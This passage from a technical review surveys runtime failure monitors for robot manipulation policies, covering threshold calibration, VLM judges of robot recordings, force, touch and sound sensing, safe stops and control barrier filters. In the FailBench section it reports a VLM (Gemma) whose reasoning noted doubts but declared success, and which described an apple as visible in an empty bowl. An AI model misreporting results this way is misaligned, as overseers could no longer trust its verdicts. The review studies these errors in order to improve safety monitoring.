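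Most of the remaining unsafe rollouts failed quickly. When a force of 25 newtons pushed the arm in the drawer task, or a fault rotated the commands by 137° or 180° in the bowl task, the arm often left the workspace within 35–39 steps. That is less than two seconds, which was too short for the evidence to accumulate. For dangers this quick, a simple limit on position or speed would probably work better than a statistical test.

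With the stop, completed tasks fell only from 12 to 10, but the faults had already ruined most of the rollouts, so there were few successes to lose. Both lost successes came from the mildest fault, a push of 10 newtons. The monitor stopped half of the rollouts with this push, even though the arm never left the workspace when the same push was applied without the stop. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 rollouts without a fault, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%.

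The experiment also gave the monitor information that a home robot wouldn't have. Its danger value came from 134 exact numbers in the simulator, including the positions of all the objects. All six faults affected how the robot carried out its commands, not what the cameras showed. It is still unknown how well the test would work with a danger value estimated from images.

### When the conditions change

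Some monitors with "adaptive" thresholds don't adapt to new conditions. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that changes over the course of a task. At each time, the threshold is the average score of successful rollouts at that time plus a calibrated margin. These values are all fixed before the robot starts, so the threshold doesn't respond to a new lamp or a worn gripper.

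Foresight uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop if the robot makes its planned movements. A second network turns the series of predictions into a failure score. On simulated household tasks that took more than 8,500 steps on average, Foresight had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 64% for the best existing method. But Zhang and colleagues chose the allowed false alarm rate that gave each method its best balanced accuracy. For Foresight, that rate was 2% on two shorter benchmarks and 20% on the household tasks. An owner who had to fix the rate in advance might get lower accuracy.

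A new policy can make a monitor less accurate even if the kitchen stays the same. On a real arm, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on rollouts of ACT, a small policy, and tested it on π0.5. The AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. When they trained on π0.5 and tested on ACT, it was 0.94. They suggest this is because π0.5 can recover from mistakes. If it misses the first toy, it may pick up the second and then go back for the first. A detector trained only on ACT may classify such a recovery as a failure.

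Including changed conditions in the training and calibration data may help. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAFE, the monitor that learns from a policy's activations. It adds distracting objects or clutter to a scene, or rewords the instruction without changing the task, and then runs the policy again. The new rollouts are added to the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold.

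On a real arm with unfamiliar objects, new tasks and different lighting, this raised the F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds, from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0. But failures were common in these tests, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.77 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0. By this measure, the improved monitor is slightly better than a constant alarm for π0-FAST and much worse for π0. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report improvements in a metric they call ROC-AUC, including a rise from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0. They calculate it from nine thresholds using a method that gives a constant alarm a score of 0, so the values aren't comparable with the AUROC figures of other monitors.

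The added rollouts help with changes that resemble them, but nobody can collect rollouts for every change in advance. The mixed calibration set also no longer has the simple guarantee. If half of the calibration rollouts have cluttered scenes but the real kitchen is tidy, the stated false alarm rate applies to neither cluttered nor tidy scenes on their own.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, let the monitor keep learning after deployment instead. After each successful rollout, their method adjusts the threshold $\tau$:

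$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(\text{false alarm} - \alpha),$$

where "false alarm" is 1 if there was one and 0 otherwise. With their step size $\eta = 0.05$ and a target $\alpha$ of 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without one lowers it by 0.005. The changes cancel out when one success in ten triggers an alarm. If a new lamp makes all scores higher, false alarms become more frequent and push the threshold up until the balance returns.

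This gives a guarantee that holds even when conditions change. After $N$ successes, the overall false alarm rate is within $21/N$ of the target. That is about two percentage points for 1,000 successes, but 21 points for 100, which is almost no guarantee. The bound applies to the average over the whole history, so a month with few false alarms can offset a week of constant ones. In simulation, the rate stayed near the target except when the lighting and the objects changed together.

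If failures no longer score higher than successes, no threshold will work well. Jadhav and colleagues showed this with 434 recorded rollouts of four VLAs on low-cost real arms. A fixed monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 on the task it was trained on to 0.536 after a switch to a different task or a new version of the policy. Their method therefore also refits the last layer of the monitor's network after each rollout, using only whether the rollout succeeded. This raised the AUROC after a switch to 0.656. In simulation, it improved the ranking on four of five sets of tasks. The gains are consistent but modest, and 0.656 is still too low for a useful alarm.

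Learning from outcomes is harder when an alarm stops the robot, because nobody finds out whether the rollout would have succeeded. In these experiments, the robot continued after each alarm, so the outcome became known. If alarms had stopped the robot, the method would never have recorded a false alarm, and each success without an alarm would have lowered the threshold slightly, until the monitor stopped almost every rollout. To prevent this, someone would have to judge after each stop whether it was necessary, or the robot would sometimes have to continue despite the alarm.

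## What do monitors miss when everything depends on cameras?

A well-chosen threshold can't make up for evidence the cameras never recorded. If the gripper hides the rim of a jar, a crooked lid can look exactly like one that is screwed on properly, and any score computed from the image will then be the same for both. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how often VLMs misjudge a robot's work from a recording.

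### How well VLMs judge finished attempts

FailBench contains 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and uses each source's outcome labels. Just over half of the attempts failed. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. People produced most of the others by staging the mistake or altering the data afterward, which can leave traces that a detector learns to recognize.

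Thirteen detectors received the instruction and the recording and had to answer whether the task had succeeded. Six were general-purpose VLMs, two were VLMs with training for robot work, and five were specialists in failure detection. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, with an average balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. The results depended heavily on the recordings:

| Recordings | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Average of all 13 |
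|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with staged mistakes | 90% | 95% | 72% |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 89% | 67% | 61% |
| Policies tested at several laboratories | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| Many different skills, by remote control | 60% | 71% | 57% |
| Assembly on a task board, by remote control | 60% | 58% | 52% |

No detector exceeded 60% on assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of evidence each task requires. Detectors do well when the outcome is visible from which object moved where, but perform close to chance when it depends on physical contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole. This is an interpretation of the errors, since nobody labeled the recordings by kind of evidence. The small parts and unfamiliar board may also have made the assembly recordings harder to judge.

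When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to declare success, which in a monitor means missed failures. Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 40% of 30 scripted kitchen failures. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that it often identified the doubtful point and then answered "success" anyway. For one failed stacking attempt, the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." The researchers read only Gemma's reasoning and followed no fixed procedure. Two of the specialist detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything.

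Gemma wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, so it had not simply rushed the cases it got wrong. But hard cases probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that extra reasoning is useless. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning on the same recordings.

Showing the model less of the image did help. In a further experiment, Gemini first marked the region that would decide the outcome, without knowing the outcome, and then judged only that region. Its average score rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct answers wrong. The gain was almost 11 points on one simulated source but about two on assembly, from 57% to 59%.

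FailBench tests verdicts on finished attempts, so these figures are not detection rates for a runtime monitor. A monitor has to decide before the result is visible, which should be harder. But it can check one step at a time, and a question such as "Is the jar in the gripper?" may be easier to answer than whether the whole task succeeded.

### Newer models

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested more recent VLMs on the same kind of question. RoboJev itself is a VLM that Chen trained further on 52,598 robot recordings, and it outputs only a probability of success. The table shows balanced accuracy.

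| Model | Low-cost SO-101 arms, 268 attempts | Other labs and robots, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 74% |
| RoboJev | 95% | 78% |
| RoboJev's base model, before the robot training | 88% | 79% |

The first column suggests progress. Its recordings come from ArmnetBench, a collection that FailBench also uses. On FailBench's ArmnetBench recordings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and Gemma 78%. The newer general-purpose models in Chen's test scored higher with only four frames from one camera. Some of the gap may come from the choice of recordings, because FailBench includes only the most successful policy in the collection, while Chen's test includes weaker ones, whose failures may be easier to recognize.

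The second column is much less encouraging. The three general-purpose models had no special training on SO-101 arms, so their lower scores on the other robots probably reflect harder or less clear recordings. Neither column includes the assembly recordings that the older models failed on. The SO-101 tasks do include putting a ring on a peg, which is easy to see, and unclipping a cable. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on those two, so a task that involves contact isn't necessarily hard to judge.

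In some recordings the outcome isn't visible to anyone. Chen had a person label 200 videos from public datasets, and that person could not judge 65 of them. On the remaining 135, the newer models were right 93–94% of the time. A monitor for such scenes would need a third answer, "cannot tell", and the robot would need to be able to move its camera or test the object in response.

### Would more examples of failure help?

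In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors are weak because examples of failure are scarce, and that researchers can create more from successful recordings. In a simulator, they altered single steps so that, for example, the gripper didn't close or missed the object. With real recordings, they left the movement unchanged and either rewrote the instruction so that it no longer matched, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. The resulting dataset has over 36,000 examples, including faulty plans as well as faulty movements.

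Guardian is an eight-billion-parameter VLM trained on these examples. It compares images from before and after a step and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On three sets of recordings outside its training data, its verdicts were correct for 86%, 77% and 85% of the steps. GPT-4o's were correct for 80%, 77% and 79%.

Pacaud and colleagues also used Guardian to check each step of a real arm's work, with up to three retries. Successes rose from 34 to 44 in 60 ordinary trials, and from 9 to 38 in another 60 trials in which a person moved or swapped the objects. Without the extra training, the same VLM reduced successes in the ordinary trials from 34 to 28 because it was poor at telling success from failure.

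Guardian's advantage disappeared on FailBench. The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of InternVL3-8B, the VLM it is based on. The table leaves out the scripted kitchen failures because calculating balanced accuracy also requires successes.

| Recordings | Guardian | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The real arm from Guardian's own paper | 74% | 58% |
| Real recordings altered by Guardian's method | 85% | 56% |
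| The other 11 sources | 60% | 64% |
| All 13 sources | 63% | 63% |

The extra training greatly improved Guardian's results on the two sources from its own project and made them slightly worse elsewhere. The other four specialists also scored below the models they started from, and RoboJev shows a similar pattern. Part of Guardian's drop may come from the format, since it learned to compare images from before and after a single step and most of FailBench consists of videos of whole tasks, although InternVL3-8B had the same inputs.

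A detector trained on constructed failures can learn only the kinds of failure they include. Swapping an instruction or an image produces examples of wrong objects and missing progress, but not of a peg that stops two millimeters short. In Pacaud and colleagues' own tests, Guardian recognized 96% of cases in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended in the wrong place or condition. The method therefore looks useful for a lab that builds failures for its own robot and cameras, but it has not produced a detector that works everywhere.

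Pacaud and colleagues also found that in 68–93% of Guardian's errors, depending on the dataset, the model had described the image wrongly before it started reasoning. More reasoning is unlikely to correct these errors.

### Hidden and tiny evidence

The gripper often blocks the camera's view. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, the wrist camera usually can't see the contact at the moment it occurs. Even when nothing blocks the view, the place where a peg meets its hole may take up only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

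The view can also mislead, and a model can misreport what the images show. In one FailBench recording, a robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. The grapes seemed to be between the jaws from one camera, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, yet Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

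Some evidence appears so briefly that it falls between the frames a model receives. Four evenly spaced frames from a one-minute recording are 20 seconds apart, long enough for a robot to spill something and move on. Sending more frames takes more time and money, and a VLM may still overlook the few that matter.

### Contact and force

A plug can look fully inserted on camera and still be a millimeter short. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control a real arm that plugged in 15 kinds of connectors, and counted an insertion only if the plug reached its mechanical stop.

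*Seeing Touch from Motion* (2026) describes similar problems in policies without a sense of touch. One didn't detect that a light bulb hadn't gone into its socket, so it never corrected the movement. Another pressed too lightly on a whiteboard and left marks behind. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), where a robot pulled objects out of a crowded space, the policy without force or touch sensing failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 times for the policy with force sensing. These results are for policies, but a monitor with the same cameras would lack the same information. Progress Probes' poor ranking on pouring coffee beans may have a related cause.

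### Steps that look alike

The same image can belong to different moments of a task. Embedding Temporal Logic, for example, confused a gripper approaching an object with one that had just released it. Earlier frames help tell such moments apart. RoboJev's AUROC on other labs' recordings was 0.89 when it received ten frames and 0.78 when it received only the final one.

Earlier frames don't help a monitor detect a failure that isn't visible yet. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout in which the gripper opened too early, 13.7 seconds into the task. The scene still looked normal, and the spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds, so a camera-only monitor had almost nothing to detect for 2.7 seconds.

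### Moved cameras and changed light

A monitor can also lose accuracy when the evidence is still visible but the whole image has changed. Mahato and Ren's probe did much worse with a shifted image than with a partly covered one. New surroundings can also make a monitor's probabilities misleading. RoboJev's predicted probability of success differed from the actual success rate by about three percentage points on average on SO-101 recordings, but by 15 points on other labs' recordings. There it often underestimated the probability of success, so a threshold chosen on the SO-101 recordings would cause extra false alarms.

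The newest VLMs may cope better with such changes. Shan and colleagues had the arm plug three kinds of connectors into a real computer while they varied the lighting, the background and the position of the sockets together. The arm succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. GPT-6 Astra also had force and touch readings, so the trials don't show how well it would have done with cameras alone.

### Answers that come too late

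A VLM's correct answer can come too late to prevent damage. Shan and colleagues note that a VLM decision takes seconds, whereas contact can change within tens of milliseconds. Their published averages work out to about 15 seconds of observation and reasoning per decision for the 15 connectors. The fastest test, which used priority processing and a memory of earlier insertions, took about eight seconds per decision. They therefore use a simple program, rather than the VLM, to limit forces. It checks the measured force many times during each movement and cancels any part of the movement that would push against a surface harder than a set limit.

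Smaller models are faster, especially when they don't write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, Guardian answers in 0.68 seconds instead of 4.3, and its accuracy on execution errors falls only from 83% to 81%. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds because it computes a single probability. Chen warns that a low average error or high confidence doesn't make RoboJev a safety monitor.

These delays add to the time before a failure becomes visible. If Guardian had started examining the spill in Dong and colleagues' example as soon as it appeared, its answer would have come at 20.7 seconds, seven seconds after the gripper opened.

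### When the monitor fails together with the policy

A monitor is most useful if it works when the policy fails, which is less likely if both depend on the same images or the same network. Li and colleagues note that most VLAs reuse an image encoder trained on pictures and captions from the internet, usually with little or no change. A separate VLM used as the monitor may contain a closely related encoder. If that encoder represents an open jar and a closed one almost identically, the policy will let go of the lid too early and the monitor will report success.

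The simplest case is a camera that stops working. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), brief losses of vision cut an ordinary policy's successes on a real robot from 14 of 30 to 2 of 30. A monitor using the same cameras would have lost its view at the same moments. A program can easily detect a missing image and raise an alarm. Glare or a misleading angle is harder to detect, because the image still arrives and nothing marks it as unreliable.

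When a test uses the policy's own failures, the measured detection rate includes the effect of shared blindness. Staged failures, such as a person dropping a jar on purpose, may hide that effect because they aren't caused by misleading camera images.

FailBench allows a rough check of whether a monitor shares a policy's blind spots. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 79% on the four real-robot sources in which policies failed on their own, and about the same on the four with staged or altered failures. Its two lowest scores were on sources where people operated the robot, so blind spots shared with a policy can't explain them. But the sources also differ in their tasks and camera positions, and nothing suggests that Gemini shares an encoder with these policies. The effect could be much larger for a monitor that uses the policy's own activations. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare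 two monitors on the same failures, one with the policy's encoder and camera and one with a different encoder and camera.

The evidence is better on whether different VLMs fail together. On average, a pair of FailBench detectors shared 28% of the errors that either made. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone, and only 55% on assembly. Eleven of the thirteen detectors all misjudged the same 59 recordings, leaving out the two that almost always answered "failure". A second VLM that sees the same images adds little if they don't show the decisive detail.

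### What force sensing adds

*Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) compares a camera monitor with one that uses force and position. The second monitor learns from a few successful runs which forces to expect at each position of the arm. During a task, it measures how far the actual force is from the expected one, relative to the normal variation, much as Seligmann and colleagues' monitor does with a policy's activations. It raises an alarm if this distance exceeds the largest value from the successful runs for that part of the movement. Suppose a full juice bottle normally pulls on the gripper with 8 newtons, give or take 0.5. If an empty one pulls with 4 newtons, the difference is eight times the normal variation, a clear anomaly. The monitor checks the arm's position relative to the glass in a similar way.

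A combined monitor runs both and uses the result from whichever is more confident at that moment. The table shows the share of frames classified correctly and the average delay between the start of a problem and the alarm for two robot tasks, locking a gripper onto a box and pouring juice.

| Monitor | Box: frames correct | Box: delay | Juice: frames correct | Juice: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
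| Camera | 79.8% | 1.23 s | 75.8% | 0.4 s |
| Force and position | 88.8% | 1.20 s | 84.5% | −0.4 s |
| Both | 88.1% | 0.47 s | 88.7% | −0.3 s |

A negative delay means the alarm came before the problem was visible. For example, the second monitor detected, before any juice spilled, that the tilted bottle had moved away from the glass. It had learned pouring from only four successful runs, while the camera monitor had learned from 544 recordings, 138 of them failures.

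The cases show why the combination helped. When juice ran down the neck of the bottle and dripped beside the glass, the forces and positions stayed normal, and only the camera monitor detected the problem. When someone pushed the arm, the force monitor reacted during the push but returned to "normal" afterward, although juice was already on the table, where the camera monitor detected it. With the box, the force monitor was the first to detect a defect that jammed the gripper, but the camera monitor was faster when the gripper missed the box.

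These results come from only two tasks, and the camera monitor was a small network that judged single images. All 27 juice tests were failures, so they don't show how often the monitors would interrupt a successful pour. Still, the force monitor has the practical advantage of reaching its accuracy with very little data. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) reports something similar for a cabling task, with an AUROC of 0.86 from ten demonstrations. The AUROC fell to 0.78 with 15 or 20 demonstrations.

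Adding other inputs to a camera monitor can improve it or make it worse. In *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), adding the robot's sensor readings improved detection and removed some false peaks in the monitor's score. Adding automatic descriptions of how objects in the scene were related made the monitor worse, probably because the descriptions were often wrong.

Experiments with robot controllers suggest that force sensing helps more in some tasks than others. When Shan and colleagues hid the force readings from GPT-6 Astra in four simulated tasks, successes fell from 38 to 33 of 40. Peg insertion successes fell only from eight to seven of ten, but all seven relied on a forceful final push, whereas seven of the eight with force readings came while the robot was carefully aligning the peg. In *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026), removing force sensing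 lowered a policy's success rate by 12–18 percentage points for a tight peg, 5–8 points for a nut and at most one point for gears. Removing vision lowered success far more, so force sensing supplements cameras rather than replacing them.

### Touch, sound and the robot's own joints

Force readings also need interpretation, because a plug meets resistance both when it slides into its socket and when it hits the panel beside it. *CoTacWAM* (2026) therefore uses a detector that keeps a history of the forces on both fingertips and of the robot's movements, and confirms a failure only if its score stays high for some time. For the jar, strong resistance suggests a tight lid if it comes after the usual number of turns, and a crooked lid if it comes after a quarter turn.

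Touch sensors work even when the fingers hide the object from the camera. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), policies with touch sensors but no wrist camera succeeded more often on contact-rich tasks than policies with a wrist camera but no touch sensors. But touch sensors register only what touches them. *RT²C* (2026) describes a robot hand that pressed on a container's latch with the middle of a finger instead of the fingertip, where the sensor was, so the policy got no signal about whether the latch had closed. The hands withdrew with the latch still open. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) reports the same weakness in a gripper whose sensor covered only the inner surface of the fingertips.

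Microphones are cheap and don't need a clear view. In *MicCheck* (2025), a small clip-on microphone on the gripper raised a policy's success rate from 40% to 80%, though with only ten rollouts per setting. It was most reliable for events with a distinctive sound, such as pulling out a plug. *M2R2* (2025) used sound to help find where one assembly step ends and the next begins, and detected 80.1% of these boundaries. Its recordings came from REASSEMBLE, the dataset used for FailBench's assembly test. Connectors click and parts knock together in these recordings, but FailBench's detectors received neither the sound nor the force readings. Their poor results on assembly therefore don't show that the failures are undetectable, but nobody has yet measured how much these signals would help.

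Every robot arm already measures the positions of its joints and gripper. Dong and colleagues gave these readings to Gemini 3.1 Pro along with the video and asked when each failure had begun. On short recordings, the share of answers within half a second of the true moment rose from 28% to 48%. It reached 71% with ProTracer, which uses the readings to choose the most informative frames and describes the movements in words. On longer recordings, however, the raw readings raised Gemini's accuracy in judging whether the robot had failed only from 67% to 68%. The gripper reading shows when the jaws opened, but a monitor needs other evidence to tell whether they should have. ProTracer also analyzes only finished recordings, so these results don't show how quickly a live monitor would react.

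### A second camera

The simplest addition is another camera view. Guardian's accuracy on execution errors, averaged over its test sets, was 72% with one view and 83% with several. Accuracy with several views was only 74% when Pacaud and colleagues joined the images into one large picture instead of keeping them separate.

The grapes recording shows the limit of this approach, since Gemma answered wrongly even though two of the three views showed the right answer. A program could query the VLM about each view separately and check again whenever the answers disagree, but this would also cause more false alarms. Extra cameras also share some of the first one's weaknesses. If the kitchen light fails, they all lose their view at once, while a force sensor in the wrist keeps working.

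## What should the robot do after an alarm?

An alarm helps only if the robot then does something better than what its policy was about to do. The best response depends on the kind of problem and on what the robot is doing at that moment.

| Response | When it fits | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and cut the power | a fixed arm with an empty gripper is about to hit something | the robot needs power to stand or to keep its grip |
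| Hold still under power | the robot is carrying a closed jar | the gripper is pressing on a finger, or a bottle is tipped |
| Go back to an earlier position | the arm has drifted, but the instruction still makes sense | something has spilled or broken |
| Make a new plan | the scene has changed, for example because a drawer has closed | the planner misjudges the scene as well |
| Correct the next movement | the movement passes slightly too close to a glass | the robot is heading for the wrong object |
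| Hand over to a fallback controller | a simpler program can still bring the robot to a safe state | the alarm comes too late |
| Ask a person | the cameras can't settle the question, or a mistake would be serious | the robot can't wait safely |

The response should also reflect how reliable the alarm is. At the rates calculated earlier for Progress Probes in a home, a monitor would interrupt about 48 good rollouts in 1,000. If the robot asks its owner each time and the answer takes a minute, these false alarms take 48 minutes. If it instead slows down for five seconds and checks again, they take four minutes. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping.

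Designers also have to decide how normal work resumes. Scianca (2021) distinguishes behaviors that stop a humanoid until a person intervenes from temporary behaviors that take control only while the danger lasts. Obi and colleagues' safety contracts are of the first kind, since any violation halts the robot permanently. A permanent halt is reasonable when a safety rule is broken, but a robot that halted this way after every missed grasp would be of little use.

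### When stopping is unsafe

Cutting the power works well for a fixed industrial arm, which comes to rest and stays there, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a humanoid's safe state as standing still and balanced, which requires power and a working balance controller.

The test robot, a Unitree G1, carried small cubes between two workstations. When someone crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency button, a safety controller sends a wireless command, and software on the robot signals the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill. The robot also stops if the connection fails, and it can't resume until an operator confirms that it may. If the command arrives in mid-step, the robot may have to put its foot down before it can stand still.

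Machine designers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brakes under power and then cuts it, and category 2 leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1. The stop seems closer to category 2, because the robot needs power to stay standing.

Other legged robots don't stop instantly either. According to Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures* for its robot RBQ, users should allow up to about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. The emergency button makes the joints resist being moved and stops them from accepting commands.

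An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, but it may drop its load if it loses power, because some grippers open without power while others keep their hold. Holding still under power can also do harm. If the arm is pouring juice at 50 ml per second when the alarm sounds, and the glass has room for another 100 ml, freezing will make the glass overflow after two seconds. The safe response is to keep moving and turn the bottle upright.

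Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers approve in advance how the robot should exit an action. They can then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing its behavior with the approved exit. In the jar task, the robot might stop if its gripper is empty, but put the jar down on a clear surface if it has already lifted it. Choosing the right exit requires a reliable estimate of the current phase, and producing that estimate is a good use for a monitor such as RoboMonitor.

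### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a general design for such handovers. A complex controller runs the system while a simpler, well-tested one stands by. At every step, a switch checks the state and hands control to the simple controller before the complex one can take the system to a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. Designs of this kind are called runtime assurance. Nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller, so it can be a VLA, but the switch and the simple controller have to be reliable.

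A stopping-distance calculation shows why the switch has to act early. If a gripper moves at speed $v$, the monitor takes $t_r$ to react and the arm brakes at a rate $a$, the gripper travels

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. Suppose it is moving toward a person's hand at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Braking alone takes 10 cm. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, measured 87 milliseconds per verdict for their anomaly monitor, and in that time the gripper covers another 9 cm. To stay at least 10 cm from the hand, the robot has to react to an image taken when the distance was still 29 cm. A switch that waited for the distance to fall below 10 cm would lead to a collision, although the fallback controller would have braked perfectly.

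The table shows the total stopping distance for this monitor and two slower ones from earlier tests, Robometer and a small VLM. In the last column, the arm brakes at only 1 m/s² because it is carrying a full cup.

| Reaction time | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s with a full cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 s (RC-NF) | 19 cm | 7 cm | 59 cm |
| 0.55 s (Robometer) | 65 cm | 30 cm | 105 cm |
| 2.3 s (small VLM) | 240 cm | 118 cm | 280 cm |

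The VLM is too slow for any arm that moves at 1 m/s over a kitchen counter. Halving the arm's speed cuts its stopping distance by more than half, which is another reason for the robot to slow down at the first sign of trouble. The stop also often came too late for fast failures in Cao and colleagues' barrier-certificate experiment.

No such simple formula exists for a walking humanoid. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a neural network to estimate the chance that a stop would succeed from the current state $x$:

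$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{the fallback controller reaches a stable pose in time, with no fall or collision} \mid x).$$

To get training data, Sun and colleagues copy states from normal operation into a simulator, start the fallback controller there and record whether the robot stops safely. Each trial gives only a yes or no, but a network trained on many trials learns roughly how often a stop succeeds from similar states. Most states in normal operation are easy to stop from and add little information, so after each round of training the method looks for the kinds of states that the network misjudges and runs more trials from them. Sun and colleagues have also used the resulting monitor on a real G1.

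The monitor starts the fallback controller when the estimate falls below a threshold $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, a stop that begins just below the threshold still fails about one time in ten, even if the estimate is perfect. A threshold closer to 1 makes stops safer but also more frequent.

The estimate applies only to the fallback controller used in training, which brings the robot to a standing pose with both arms raised. This is sensible for an empty-handed robot, but one carrying a pot of soup would need a different fallback and a newly trained monitor. If a stop is no longer possible, *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) switches to a damping policy, which presumably softens the fall.

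In both humanoid systems, a neural network determines whether a stop is possible. This weakens the Simplex argument, because the switch was supposed to be one of the parts engineers could trust.

### Changing a movement as little as possible

Handing over control is excessive if the policy's movement is right except that it passes too close to a glass. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes each movement only as much as safety requires.

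Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which gives the safety margin in state $x$. It is positive in safe states, zero at their boundary and negative beyond it. The filter permits only movements for which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is now a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it has reached zero. Unlike Cao and colleagues' barrier certificates, a control barrier function determines which movements the robot may make.

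Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line toward a glass and has to stay 5 cm away. The margin $h$ is the distance minus 5 cm, and it shrinks at the gripper's speed $v$, so $\dot h = -v$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second, the condition becomes $v \le 2h$. The policy asks for 30 cm/s the whole way:

| Distance to the glass | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
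| 35 cm | 30 cm | 60 cm/s | 30 cm/s |
| 20 cm | 15 cm | 30 cm/s | 30 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 6 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm/s | 0 cm/s |

The filter does nothing until the gripper is 20 cm away, and then slows it more and more. In this example it would leave any sideways movement alone. In general, it looks for the permitted command $u$ that is closest to the policy's command:

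$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha(h).$$

The factor in $\alpha$ determines how hard the arm has to brake. A gripper that follows the limit $v = 2h$ decelerates at $2v$, which is 0.6 m/s² at 30 cm/s. With a factor of 10, the robot could approach the glass much faster but would have to brake at 3 m/s² at the same speed. If the motors can't brake that hard, the guarantee no longer holds.

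*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to the VLA π0.5. The filter needs the positions and shapes of obstacles, which a VLA doesn't output. To get them, AEGIS prompts a VLM with the instruction and an image to name the most dangerous obstacle, such as "red milk carton". An object detector locates the obstacle, depth readings give a set of 3D points on it, and AEGIS fits an ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and $h$ measures the gap between the two. Correcting a movement takes 0.36 milliseconds, about a fiftieth of the time π0.5 takes to predict one.

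Hu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on 1,600 episodes, with an obstacle either near the target or in the robot's path:

| Commands | Collision-free: π0.5 alone | Collision-free: with filter | Task completed: π0.5 alone | Task completed: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter also helped the robot complete more tasks, because a knocked-over obstacle can block the target. The exception was long tasks with position and rotation commands, where completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones. The policy may then behave erratically and fail to resume the task.

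Hu and colleagues prove that the hand never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. These conditions didn't always hold, and 22–31% of the episodes with the filter had a collision. The VLM sometimes named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the program discarded too many points and made the ellipsoid too small. The filter also protects only the hand, so it wouldn't stop the jar robot's elbow from knocking a glass off the counter.

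### When the obstacle moves

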